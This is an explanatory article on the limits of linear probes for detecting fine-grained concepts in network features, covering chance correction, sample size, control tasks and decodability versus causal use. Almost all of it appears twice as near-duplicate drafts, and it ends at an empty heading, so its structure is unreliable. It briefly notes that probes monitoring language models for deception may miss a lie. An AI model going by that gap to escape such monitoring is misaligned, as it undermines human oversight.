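# Limits of linear probes in detecting fine-grained concepts in neural network features

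## What a linear probe measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called features or activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these features to predict a property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a bird or whether a sentence is true. The features are called frozen because the network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

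Probes take little compute to train, and researchers use them to apply a large network's features to a new task, to study what a language model represents, and to monitor language models for deceptive or harmful output. In all these uses, they tend to do well on broad categories and worse on narrow ones. A probe that separates animals from vehicles almost without error may confuse two species of gull, and a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not separate a lie from an honest mistake. A low score on a narrow distinction can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

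### The decision rule

Write h for the feature vector of one input, a list of d numbers. A probe for a yes-or-no question has a weight vector w, also of length d, and a constant b. It answers "yes" when

w · h + b > 0,

where w · h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. Geometrically, w is a direction in feature space and the probe looks only at how far along that direction an input lies. Two inputs that differ only at right angles to w get the same score.

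In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) described a linear probe for many classes. The probe has one weight vector per class, stacked into a matrix W, and outputs softmax(Wh + b), which converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network so that training the probe would not change it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos, a probe on the raw input got 99% of test images wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last.

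That decline occurs even though no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer it is computed from, a rule called the data processing inequality. The form of the information improves with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. A linear probe therefore measures whether a label can be read along a straight direction, and a label with a low score may still be readable in some other form.

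### How a probe gets its direction

Every linear probe uses the same decision rule. The training methods differ in how they pick w and b.

A difference-of-means probe averages the feature vectors of each class in the training set and takes w as the vector from one average to the other. The threshold is usually halfway between the two averages. The method needs no optimisation, and it doesn't account for how the examples scatter around their averages.

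Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^−(w·h+b)) as the probability of "yes" and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and with confidence barely change the weights, so the fit depends mostly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. With labels y = +1 and −1, it finds the shortest w for which y(w · h + b) is at least 1 on every training example, and the margin is then 2 divided by the length of w. Only the examples on the edge of the margin determine the boundary. A "soft" version allows some violations but penalizes them.

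The three methods end up with nearly the same w when the noise is the same in all directions and examples are plentiful, but they differ when some directions are much noisier than others. Suppose two gull species differ slightly in a direction with little noise and slightly more in a very noisy one. The difference of means gives the noisy direction more weight because the averages are further apart there, while logistic regression can learn to discount it. The choice of probe can therefore matter more for fine labels than for coarse ones. A probe's accuracy also depends on regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the split into training and test data (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026, *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

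For all three, accuracy on the training set can be worthless as evidence. With 100 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so only accuracy on held-out examples counts. Below, a property is linearly decodable if a linear probe reads it well above chance on examples it did not train on.

### Granularity, and why chance matters

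Granularity means how finely a set of labels divides its subject. For example, a label tree might first separate animals from vehicles, then divide animals into birds, mammals and so on, birds into gulls, sparrows and others, and gulls into herring gulls, ring-billed gulls and a few dozen more species. A label higher up is a superclass of those beneath it, and they are its subclasses. A probe that correctly identifies a bird's species also identifies the animal as a bird, but a probe that detects birds perfectly may be unable to distinguish their species.

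Finer labels usually come in larger numbers, and this distorts raw scores. Guessing between animal and vehicle is right half the time, guessing among 200 species once in 200. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 with two classes and about 0.75 with 200. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) gives this as the general form of the kappa statistics, which differ among themselves in how they estimate chance. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) explains the purpose: subtracting the expected accuracy removes differences between datasets in the number of classes and in their balance, so that two problems become comparable.

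Class balance needs a separate check because a probe that mostly predicts the common labels can still have high overall accuracy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) counted open brackets in Python code and found that only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 chunks, with high counts very rare. Overall accuracy differed by as much as 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

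Correcting for chance does not make a 200-way task equivalent to a two-way task, because each added class is another that could outscore the right one. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) shows that, if the classes are drawn at random from one population and the classifier scores each class independently, the expected accuracy with k classes is the (k − 1)st moment of a certain distribution. In a simplified case, the right class outscores each randomly drawn wrong class with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Accuracy is then 95% with two classes and 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, with twenty. The chance-corrected scores are 0.90 and 0.34, though the features are the same. The cleanest comparison of coarse and fine concepts keeps the number of classes the same, for instance by comparing accuracy on pairs of species with accuracy on pairs of broad categories.

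### Four explanations for a failed probe

Suppose a probe for telling apart two gull species scores 55% on held-out photographs, half of them of each species. There are four possible explanations, and each can be tested.

| Explanation | Test | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent from the features | Train a flexible nonlinear probe on many examples, here and on an earlier layer or the raw input | Near chance here, well above chance on the earlier layer or input |
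| The features encode it nonlinearly | Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same examples | The nonlinear probe scores clearly higher on held-out examples |
| The probe had too few labelled examples | Retrain on larger and larger training sets | Held-out accuracy keeps rising |
| The probe learned a correlated feature | Score it on examples where that feature no longer goes with the label | Accuracy drops, sometimes below chance |

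The absence of a property is the hardest to establish, because a probe that fails to find it may be the wrong kind of probe. The strength of the claim therefore depends on the range of probes tried. Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who removed a property from features until one type of nonlinear classifier could no longer find it, but another type still could.

The smallest example of nonlinear encoding uses two features, each either +1 or −1. The features have the same sign in class A and opposite signs in class B. Both classes average to zero on both features, so the difference of means is zero. No straight boundary separates the classes well, however many examples a researcher collects, but a classifier that can multiply the two features separates them perfectly. Less artificial cases occur in language models, including concepts that depend on the magnitude of a feature.

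A correlated feature often goes unnoticed because the probe seems to work. If most herring gulls in the training photographs stand on harbour walls, a probe can score well by detecting harbours and then fail on photographs of gulls on a beach. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained probes on photographs with two kinds of object, such as a cat or a dog together with a chair or a couch. They discarded images until all combinations were equally common because, they point out, a probe could otherwise learn to infer the presence of one object from the other.

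The explanations can also be true at the same time. A probe may improve with more examples and then level off at 84% because the two classes overlap in the features, and more labels won't separate them.

### A worked example: too few examples

The third explanation allows an exact treatment, and the result shows how easily a shortage of labels passes for missing information.

Suppose two classes have means +μ and −μ in d dimensions, each at distance m = ‖μ‖ from the midpoint. Examples of each class vary around their mean with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on n labelled examples of each class.

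If the researcher knew μ exactly, the probe would point along μ. A new example from the positive class would land on average m units on the correct side of the boundary, with noise of standard deviation 1. The accuracy would therefore be Φ(m), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and this is the highest accuracy a probe can reach.

The researcher has only estimates. Averaging n examples leaves noise of variance 1/n per dimension in each class average. Half the difference between the two averages is therefore

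w = μ + g,

where g is random error with variance 1/(2n) in each dimension. The size of w does not affect the decision, so taking half is harmless.

Now score a new positive example x = μ + ε, where ε is its own noise, with the threshold at the midpoint. The signal part of the score, w · μ, equals m² + g · μ. The second term has a standard deviation of only m/√(2n), so the signal is close to m². The noise part, w · ε, has a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The squared length of w is about m² + d/(2n), because the errors in d dimensions each add 1/(2n). Signal divided by noise gives

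accuracy ≈ Φ( m² / √(m² + d/(2n)) ).

The term d/(2n) accounts for the error from having to estimate the direction. Each of the d dimensions contributes a small error, and these add up. The table gives the accuracy for d = 2,048, the width of ResNet-50's last feature layer, with m = 3 for a coarse distinction and m = 1 for a fine one.

| Examples per class | Coarse (m = 3) | Fine (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
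| 5 | 73% | 53% |
| 50 | 95% | 59% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 82% |
| No limit (ceiling) | 99.9% | 84% |

The network encodes the fine distinction, and a probe trained on enough labels detects it with 84% accuracy. But a researcher who compared the two probes at 50 examples per class would probably conclude that the network encodes the coarse distinction and has mostly discarded the fine one. When estimation error dominates, the quantity inside Φ is roughly m²√(2n/d), so a distinction one third as wide needs about 3⁴ = 81 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Labeled datasets usually have fewer examples for finer distinctions, such as thousands of photographs of birds but only a few dozen of any one species.

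*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) derives the error of the nearest-centroid classifier, which is another name for the difference-of-means probe. Its fourth theorem reduces to the formula above when both classes have n examples and the class averages are 2m apart. The paper also proves that when the dimensions outnumber the examples by enough, a classifier that uses every dimension can do no better than guessing, even if the classes are perfectly separable.

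The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions, uncorrelated and the same in both classes. Real features break these assumptions. The derivation also requires d to be large enough for the length of w to settle near its expected value, and n to be large enough for the errors in w · μ and in the estimated midpoint to stay small, so the row for five examples is rough. The percentages apply only to the difference-of-means probe, and a probe that exploits some structure in the features can do much better with the same labels. Fan and Fan ran a simulation with 4,500 dimensions, of which about 90 carried signal, and 30 training examples per class. The classifier that used all dimensions was wrong 25% of the time. When they kept only the dimensions where the training classes differed most clearly, the error fell to 1.3% at the best cut-off. A probe that selects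 features may therefore find a fine distinction that a plain probe misses if the distinction sits in a few features, but selection helps little if the distinction is spread thinly over all of them.

### Control tasks: is it the features or the probe?

A high score raises the opposite worry, that the probe may have learned the task itself from features that only let it tell inputs apart. Alain and Bengio had already found that a probe can succeed on an untrained network. When they passed images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2%.

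*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. The paper used ELMo, a language model that produces a feature vector for each word in the context of its sentence, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task has the same inputs and the same 45 outputs, but each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

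A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the MLP could have memorised almost any tagging. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its score on the real task (97.2%) but lowered its control score to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, because the rules of grammar take fewer examples to learn than a random list does.

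The largest share of the MLP's small advantage over the linear probe, though not necessarily most of it, came from distinguishing nouns from adjectives in front of another noun, as in "rental equipment". That looks like a fine distinction that ELMo encodes nonlinearly. But the MLP also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them into its own category. So a nonlinear probe that beats a linear one on fine labels may have read the distinction from the features or constructed it from coarser information. The second test in the table of explanations therefore needs a control task alongside it.

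Ranking a network's layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input words, so its probes may rely more on word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the selectivity measure by applying it to a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. This probe scored 74.5% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. The selectivity measure ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests ranked it the most selective. The study attributes the contradiction to the measure's assumption that nothing in the features can help a probe learn random labels. If that were true, a probe would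 learn the control task equally well from any features, but it learns better from features that make words easy to identify. This objection seems right to me, but it is more a reason to reinterpret the control score than to stop using one.

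## What a linear probe measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called features or activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these features to predict a property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a bird or whether a sentence is true. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns, so the features are called frozen.

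Probes take little compute to train. Researchers use them to apply a large network's features to a new task, to study what a language model represents, and to monitor language models for deceptive or harmful output. In all these uses, probes tend to do well on broad categories and worse on narrow ones. A probe that separates animals from vehicles almost without error may confuse two species of gull, and a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not separate a lie from an honest mistake. A low score on the narrow distinction can have several causes, each with a different remedy.

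### The decision rule

Write h for the feature vector of one input, a list of d numbers. A probe for a yes-or-no question has a weight vector w, also of length d, and a constant b. It answers "yes" when

w · h + b > 0,

where w · h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. Geometrically, w is a direction in feature space, and only an input's position along that direction affects the answer. Two inputs that differ only at right angles to w get the same score.

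Alain and Bengio (2016) describe the version for many classes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The probe has one weight vector per class, stacked into a matrix W, and outputs the class probabilities softmax(Wh + b). They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, and they kept the probe's training signal from reaching the network so that training the probe would not change it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last.

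That decline reflects a change in the form of the information about the label. The amount cannot increase with depth, because each layer computes its output from the layer before (the data processing inequality). Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures whether a label is readable along a straight direction. A label with a low score may still be readable in another form.

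### How a probe gets its direction

Every linear probe uses the same decision rule. The training methods differ in how they pick w and b.

A difference-of-means probe averages the feature vectors of each class in the training set and takes w as the vector from one average to the other. The threshold usually sits halfway between the two averages. The method needs no optimisation, and it ignores how the examples scatter around their averages.

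Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^−(w·h+b)) as the probability of "yes" and adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the training labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and with confidence barely affect the weights, so the fit depends mostly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest empty margin on either side. With labels y = +1 and −1, it finds the shortest w for which y(w · h + b) is at least 1 on every training example. The width of the margin is 2 divided by the length of w, and only the examples on its edge determine the boundary. A "soft" version allows some violations but adds a penalty for each.

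When the noise is the same in all directions and examples are plentiful, the three methods end up with nearly the same w. They differ when some directions are much noisier than others. Suppose two gull species differ slightly in a direction with little noise and slightly more in a very noisy one. The difference of means gives the noisy direction more weight because the averages lie further apart there, while logistic regression can learn to give it less weight. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) lists other settings that affect a probe's result: regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the split into training and test data.

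With 100 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one. High accuracy on the training set is then not evidence that a property is linearly decodable, whichever of the three methods is used. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well above chance on examples held out of its training set.

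### Granularity, and why chance matters

Granularity is how finely a set of labels divides its subject. For example, the top level of a label tree might separate animals from vehicles. Lower levels divide animals into groups such as birds and mammals, birds into groups such as gulls and sparrows, and gulls into species such as herring gulls and ring-billed gulls. Each label is a superclass of the labels beneath it, which are its subclasses. A probe that correctly identifies a bird's species also identifies it as a bird, but a probe that detects birds perfectly may provide no information about their species.

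Finer labels usually come in larger numbers, and this distorts raw scores. Guessing between animal and vehicle is right half the time, guessing among 200 species once in 200. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 with two classes and about 0.75 with 200. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) gives this as the general form of the kappa statistics, which differ among themselves in how they estimate chance. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) explains the purpose: subtracting the expected accuracy removes differences between datasets in the number of classes and in their balance, so that two problems become comparable.

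A probe that mostly predicts the common labels can have high overall accuracy, so class balance should be checked separately. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) counted open brackets in Python code and found that only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 chunks, with the deep ones very rare. On that data, overall accuracy differed by as much as 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

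Correcting for chance does not make a 200-way task equivalent to a two-way task, because with more classes the right one has more rivals to outscore. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) shows that, if the classes are drawn at random from one population and the classifier learns its scoring functions independently, the expected accuracy with k classes is the (k − 1)st moment of a certain distribution. In a simplified case, if the right class outscores each rival with probability 0.95, independently of the others, accuracy is 95% with two classes and about 38% (0.95^19) with twenty. The chance-corrected scores are 0.90 and 0.34, though the features are the same. The cleanest comparison of coarse and fine concepts keeps the number of classes fixed, for instance by comparing accuracy on pairs of species with accuracy on pairs of broad categories.

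### Four explanations for a failed probe

Suppose a probe for two equally common gull species scores 55% on held-out photographs. Four explanations are open, and each has a test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent from the features | Train a flexible nonlinear probe on many examples, here and on an earlier layer or the raw input | Near chance here, well above chance on the earlier layer or input |
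| The features encode it nonlinearly | Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same examples | The nonlinear probe scores clearly higher on held-out examples |
| The probe had too few labelled examples | Retrain on larger and larger training sets | Held-out accuracy keeps rising |
| The probe learned a correlated feature | Score it on examples where that feature no longer goes with the label | Accuracy drops, sometimes below chance |

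The absence of a property is the hardest to establish, because when one kind of probe fails, another might still detect the property. A claim of absence is therefore only as strong as the range of probes tried. Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who removed a property from features until one type of nonlinear classifier could no longer find it, but another type still could.

The smallest example of nonlinear encoding uses two features, each either +1 or −1. Class A has the same sign on both, and class B has opposite signs. Both classes average to zero on both features, so the difference between their means is zero and gives a difference-of-means probe no direction to use. No straight boundary classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, regardless of how much data is collected. A classifier that can multiply the two features gets all four right. Less artificial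 cases occur in language models, including concepts that depend on the magnitude of a feature.

A correlated feature often goes unnoticed because the probe seems to work. If most herring gulls in the training photographs stand on harbour walls, a probe can score well by detecting harbours and then fail on a beach. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained probes on photographs with two kinds of object, such as a cat or a dog together with a chair or a couch. They discarded images until all combinations were equally common, because otherwise a probe could learn the presence of one object from the other.

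The explanations can also be true at the same time. A probe may improve with more examples and then level off at 84% because the two classes overlap in the features, and more labelled examples cannot separate them.

### A worked example: too few examples

The shortage of examples allows an exact treatment, and the result shows how easily it passes for missing information.

Suppose two classes have means +μ and −μ, each at distance m (the length of μ) from the midpoint. Examples in each class vary around their mean with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on n labelled examples from each class.

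If the researcher knew μ exactly, the probe would point along μ. A new example from the positive class would land on average m units on the correct side of the boundary, with noise of standard deviation 1. The probe would then reach the highest possible accuracy, Φ(m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The researcher has only estimates. Averaging n examples leaves noise of variance 1/n per dimension in each class average. Half the difference between the two averages is therefore

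w = μ + g,

where g is random error with variance 1/(2n) in each dimension. (The length of w does not affect the decision, so taking half is harmless.)

Now score a new positive example x = μ + ε, where ε is its own noise, with the threshold at the midpoint. The signal part of the score, w · μ, equals m² + g · μ. The second term has a standard deviation of only m/√(2n), so the signal is close to m². The noise part, w · ε, has a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The squared length of w is about m² + d/(2n), because the errors in d dimensions each add 1/(2n). Signal divided by noise gives

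accuracy ≈ Φ( m² / √(m² + d/(2n)) ).

The term d/(2n) accounts for the error in estimating the direction. Each dimension adds only a small error, but the total grows with d. The table gives the accuracy for d = 2,048, the number of channels in ResNet-50's last block, with m = 3 for a coarse distinction and m = 1 for a fine one.

| Examples per class | Coarse (m = 3) | Fine (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
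| 5 | 73% | 53% |
| 50 | 95% | 59% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 82% |
| No limit (ceiling) | 99.9% | 84% |

The network encodes both distinctions, and a probe trained on enough labels can classify the fine one with close to 84% accuracy. With only 50 examples per class, however, a researcher who compared the two probes would probably conclude that the network encodes the coarse distinction and has mostly discarded the fine one. When estimation error dominates, the quantity inside Φ is roughly m²√(2n/d), so a distinction one third as wide needs about 3⁴ = 81 times as many examples for the same accuracy. Label sets usually have fewer examples for fine distinctions, with far more photographs of birds than of any one species.

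The formula above is a special case of a theorem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008). The theorem gives the error of the nearest-centroid classifier, which is another name for the difference-of-means probe, and it reduces to the formula when both classes have n examples and the class averages are 2m apart. Fan and Fan also showed that a closely related classifier can do no better than guessing, even on a perfectly separable problem, if it uses every dimension and the signal is weak relative to the number of dimensions.

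Real features break the assumptions of this derivation. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions, uncorrelated and the same in both classes. It also needs d large enough for the length of w to be close to its expected value, and n large enough for the errors in w · μ and in the estimated midpoint to be small, so the row for five examples is rough. A probe that exploits structure in the features can do much better with the same labels. In a simulation by Fan and Fan with 4,500 dimensions, about 90 of which carried signal, and 30 training examples per class, a classifier that used all dimensions was wrong 25% of the time. When they kept only the dimensions where the training classes differed most clearly, the error fell to 1.3% at the best cut-off. If a fine distinction sits in a few features, a probe that selects features may find it where a probe that uses all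 of them fails, but selection helps little when the distinction is spread thinly over all the features.

### Control tasks

A high score can mislead too, because the probe may have learned the task itself from features that only tell inputs apart. Alain and Bengio found that a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. On handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

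*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. The probes predicted a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Their inputs came from ELMo, a language model that produces a feature vector for each word based on its sentence. The control task has the same inputs and the same 45 outputs, but each word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

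A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, because the MLP could have memorised almost any tagging. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its score on the real task (97.2%) but cut its control score to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that parts of speech take fewer examples to learn than a random list does.

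The largest part of the MLP's small advantage over the linear probe came from distinguishing nouns from adjectives in front of another noun, as in "rental equipment". ELMo may encode this subtle distinction nonlinearly. But the MLP also often mislabeled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them into its own category. So when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on fine labels, it may have extracted the distinction from the features or constructed it from coarser information in them. Testing for nonlinear encoding by comparing the two kinds of probe therefore also requires a control task.

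Ranking a network's layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the raw word, so its probes may rely more on word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this measure. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe scored 74.5% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that features cannot encode anything relevant to random labels. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same for any features. In Hewitt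 and Liang's own results, however, the linear probe's control accuracy works out at 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second, which suggests that the features also matter. A control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily a word can be identified from its features.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features, so a probe that needs many examples to become accurate scores worse than one that needs few.

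Later work has bent control tasks to suspicions of its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a patch, in which researchers copy a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run, would succeed. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, and against it every one of 50 probes kept an advantage, on average 0.28 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

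### Decodable and used

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information that the network doesn't use. The probe's weights are trained separately from the network's, so the network's later layers may use a different direction or none at all. To find out, a researcher has to change the features and measure how the network's output changes.

Jiang shows that deleting the component of h along w usually leaves the information in the features. This deletion is the common method for testing whether a network needed the information, and a large drop in performance is taken as proof that it did. Suppose the features hold the same label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can recover y from the second just as well. The network's performance drops sharply if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses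 the second, but the label is still present either way. Jiang trained small sequence models on formal tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. In a model based on the Mamba architecture, a refitted probe scored 0.988 after the deletion, compared with 0.987 before.

A stricter test removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all those directions together. On the bit-string task and a second task about permutations, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. So the models had depended on information that the simpler test suggested they didn't use. In one training run, however, a fresh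 probe was at chance after 23 deletions, and the model still solved the task as well as before. The results vary a good deal between runs, and in larger pretrained models the procedure seldom reduced the probe to chance.

The layer where a probe best reads a variable can also differ from the layer where the network is most sensitive to it. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, to track bracket depth. The probe scored 98.8% at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

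Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct weights with what the model responds to. They split the model's activations into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active parts. They then ranked the components by alignment with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. The top 100 in each ranking had 12 components in common. Removing components that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Part of this gap comes from the ranking method, which ignores how active a component is. A selection that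 took activity into account flipped 17.6%.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper split between the components that feed a toxicity probe and those that feed the next word in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the components that fed only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that fed only the next word changed it every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only components changed a quarter of next words. In Llama-3.2-1B, that removal barely changed the truthfulness score. These tests also checked only the next word, so they could miss a concept's effect on later text.

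A linear probe can decode a value from a model's activations even when the model isn't using that value. Chun and colleagues had a language model evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step, and measured how cleanly its activations separated "true" from "false" for each sub-expression. Separation peaked just before the model wrote down a sub-expression's value, fell, then rose to a lower peak when that value was needed for the next level up. Probe accuracy for the same value stayed high long after the first peak, so it gave little indication of whether the model was using the value at a given point or the value was merely recoverable.

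## Image classifiers trained on broad labels

Training a network only on the labels "bird" and "mammal" does not reward it for telling a gull from a sparrow, but its features may separate the two anyway. Such networks offer a clean test of whether the features lack a fine distinction, because the researcher decides which distinctions the training labels contain.

In one well-known experiment, the distinction between subclasses survived almost intact in a classifier trained on broad labels, although there is a theoretical reason to expect it to disappear. Whether it survives depends largely on how closely the subclasses under one label resemble each other.

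### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that in this late phase, the last-layer features of training images with the same label converge towards their average. They called this neural collapse. The class averages also become equally distant from one another. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its features converge to ten points, which span only nine dimensions around their common average.

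If collapse were complete, a network trained on the label "bird" would produce the same features for every bird in the training set, and no probe of any kind could recover the species. The usual measure of how close a network has come to this state is

NC1 = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes. Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class averages differ and is zero along all others. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the trace is simply the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. NC1 falls towards 0 as the features collapse. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends such measures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the broader labels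 above them, so that researchers can follow each level separately during training.

A linear probe can separate subclasses almost perfectly even when NC1 is near 0. Suppose two superclasses have averages at +10 and −10 on one feature. Within each, two subclasses have averages at +0.1 and −0.1 on a second feature, and the noise on both features has a standard deviation of 0.02. NC1 is then 0.000002, which looks like complete collapse. But each subclass average lies five standard deviations from the boundary between the subclasses, so a linear probe would misclassify about three images in ten million. NC1 doesn't measure the separation between subclasses here because the superclass averages don't differ on the second feature, so the pseudo-inverse gives that feature no weight. With five classes, NC1 measures variation along at most four directions in the 512-dimensional space of ResNet-18's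 last layer. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights could also fail to separate the subclasses, since a feature with small values needs a large weight. Rescaling all features to the same variance first avoids that problem.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) identifies collapse as the best solution to the training problem for the networks in its title, but ordinary training may stop short of it. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes how this happens in the common setup of a cross-entropy loss with a penalty on the final classifier's weights. If the classifier's weights shrink while the features grow, the outputs stay the same and the penalty falls. The loss can therefore approach zero without collapse.

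### CIFAR-10 in five arbitrary pairs

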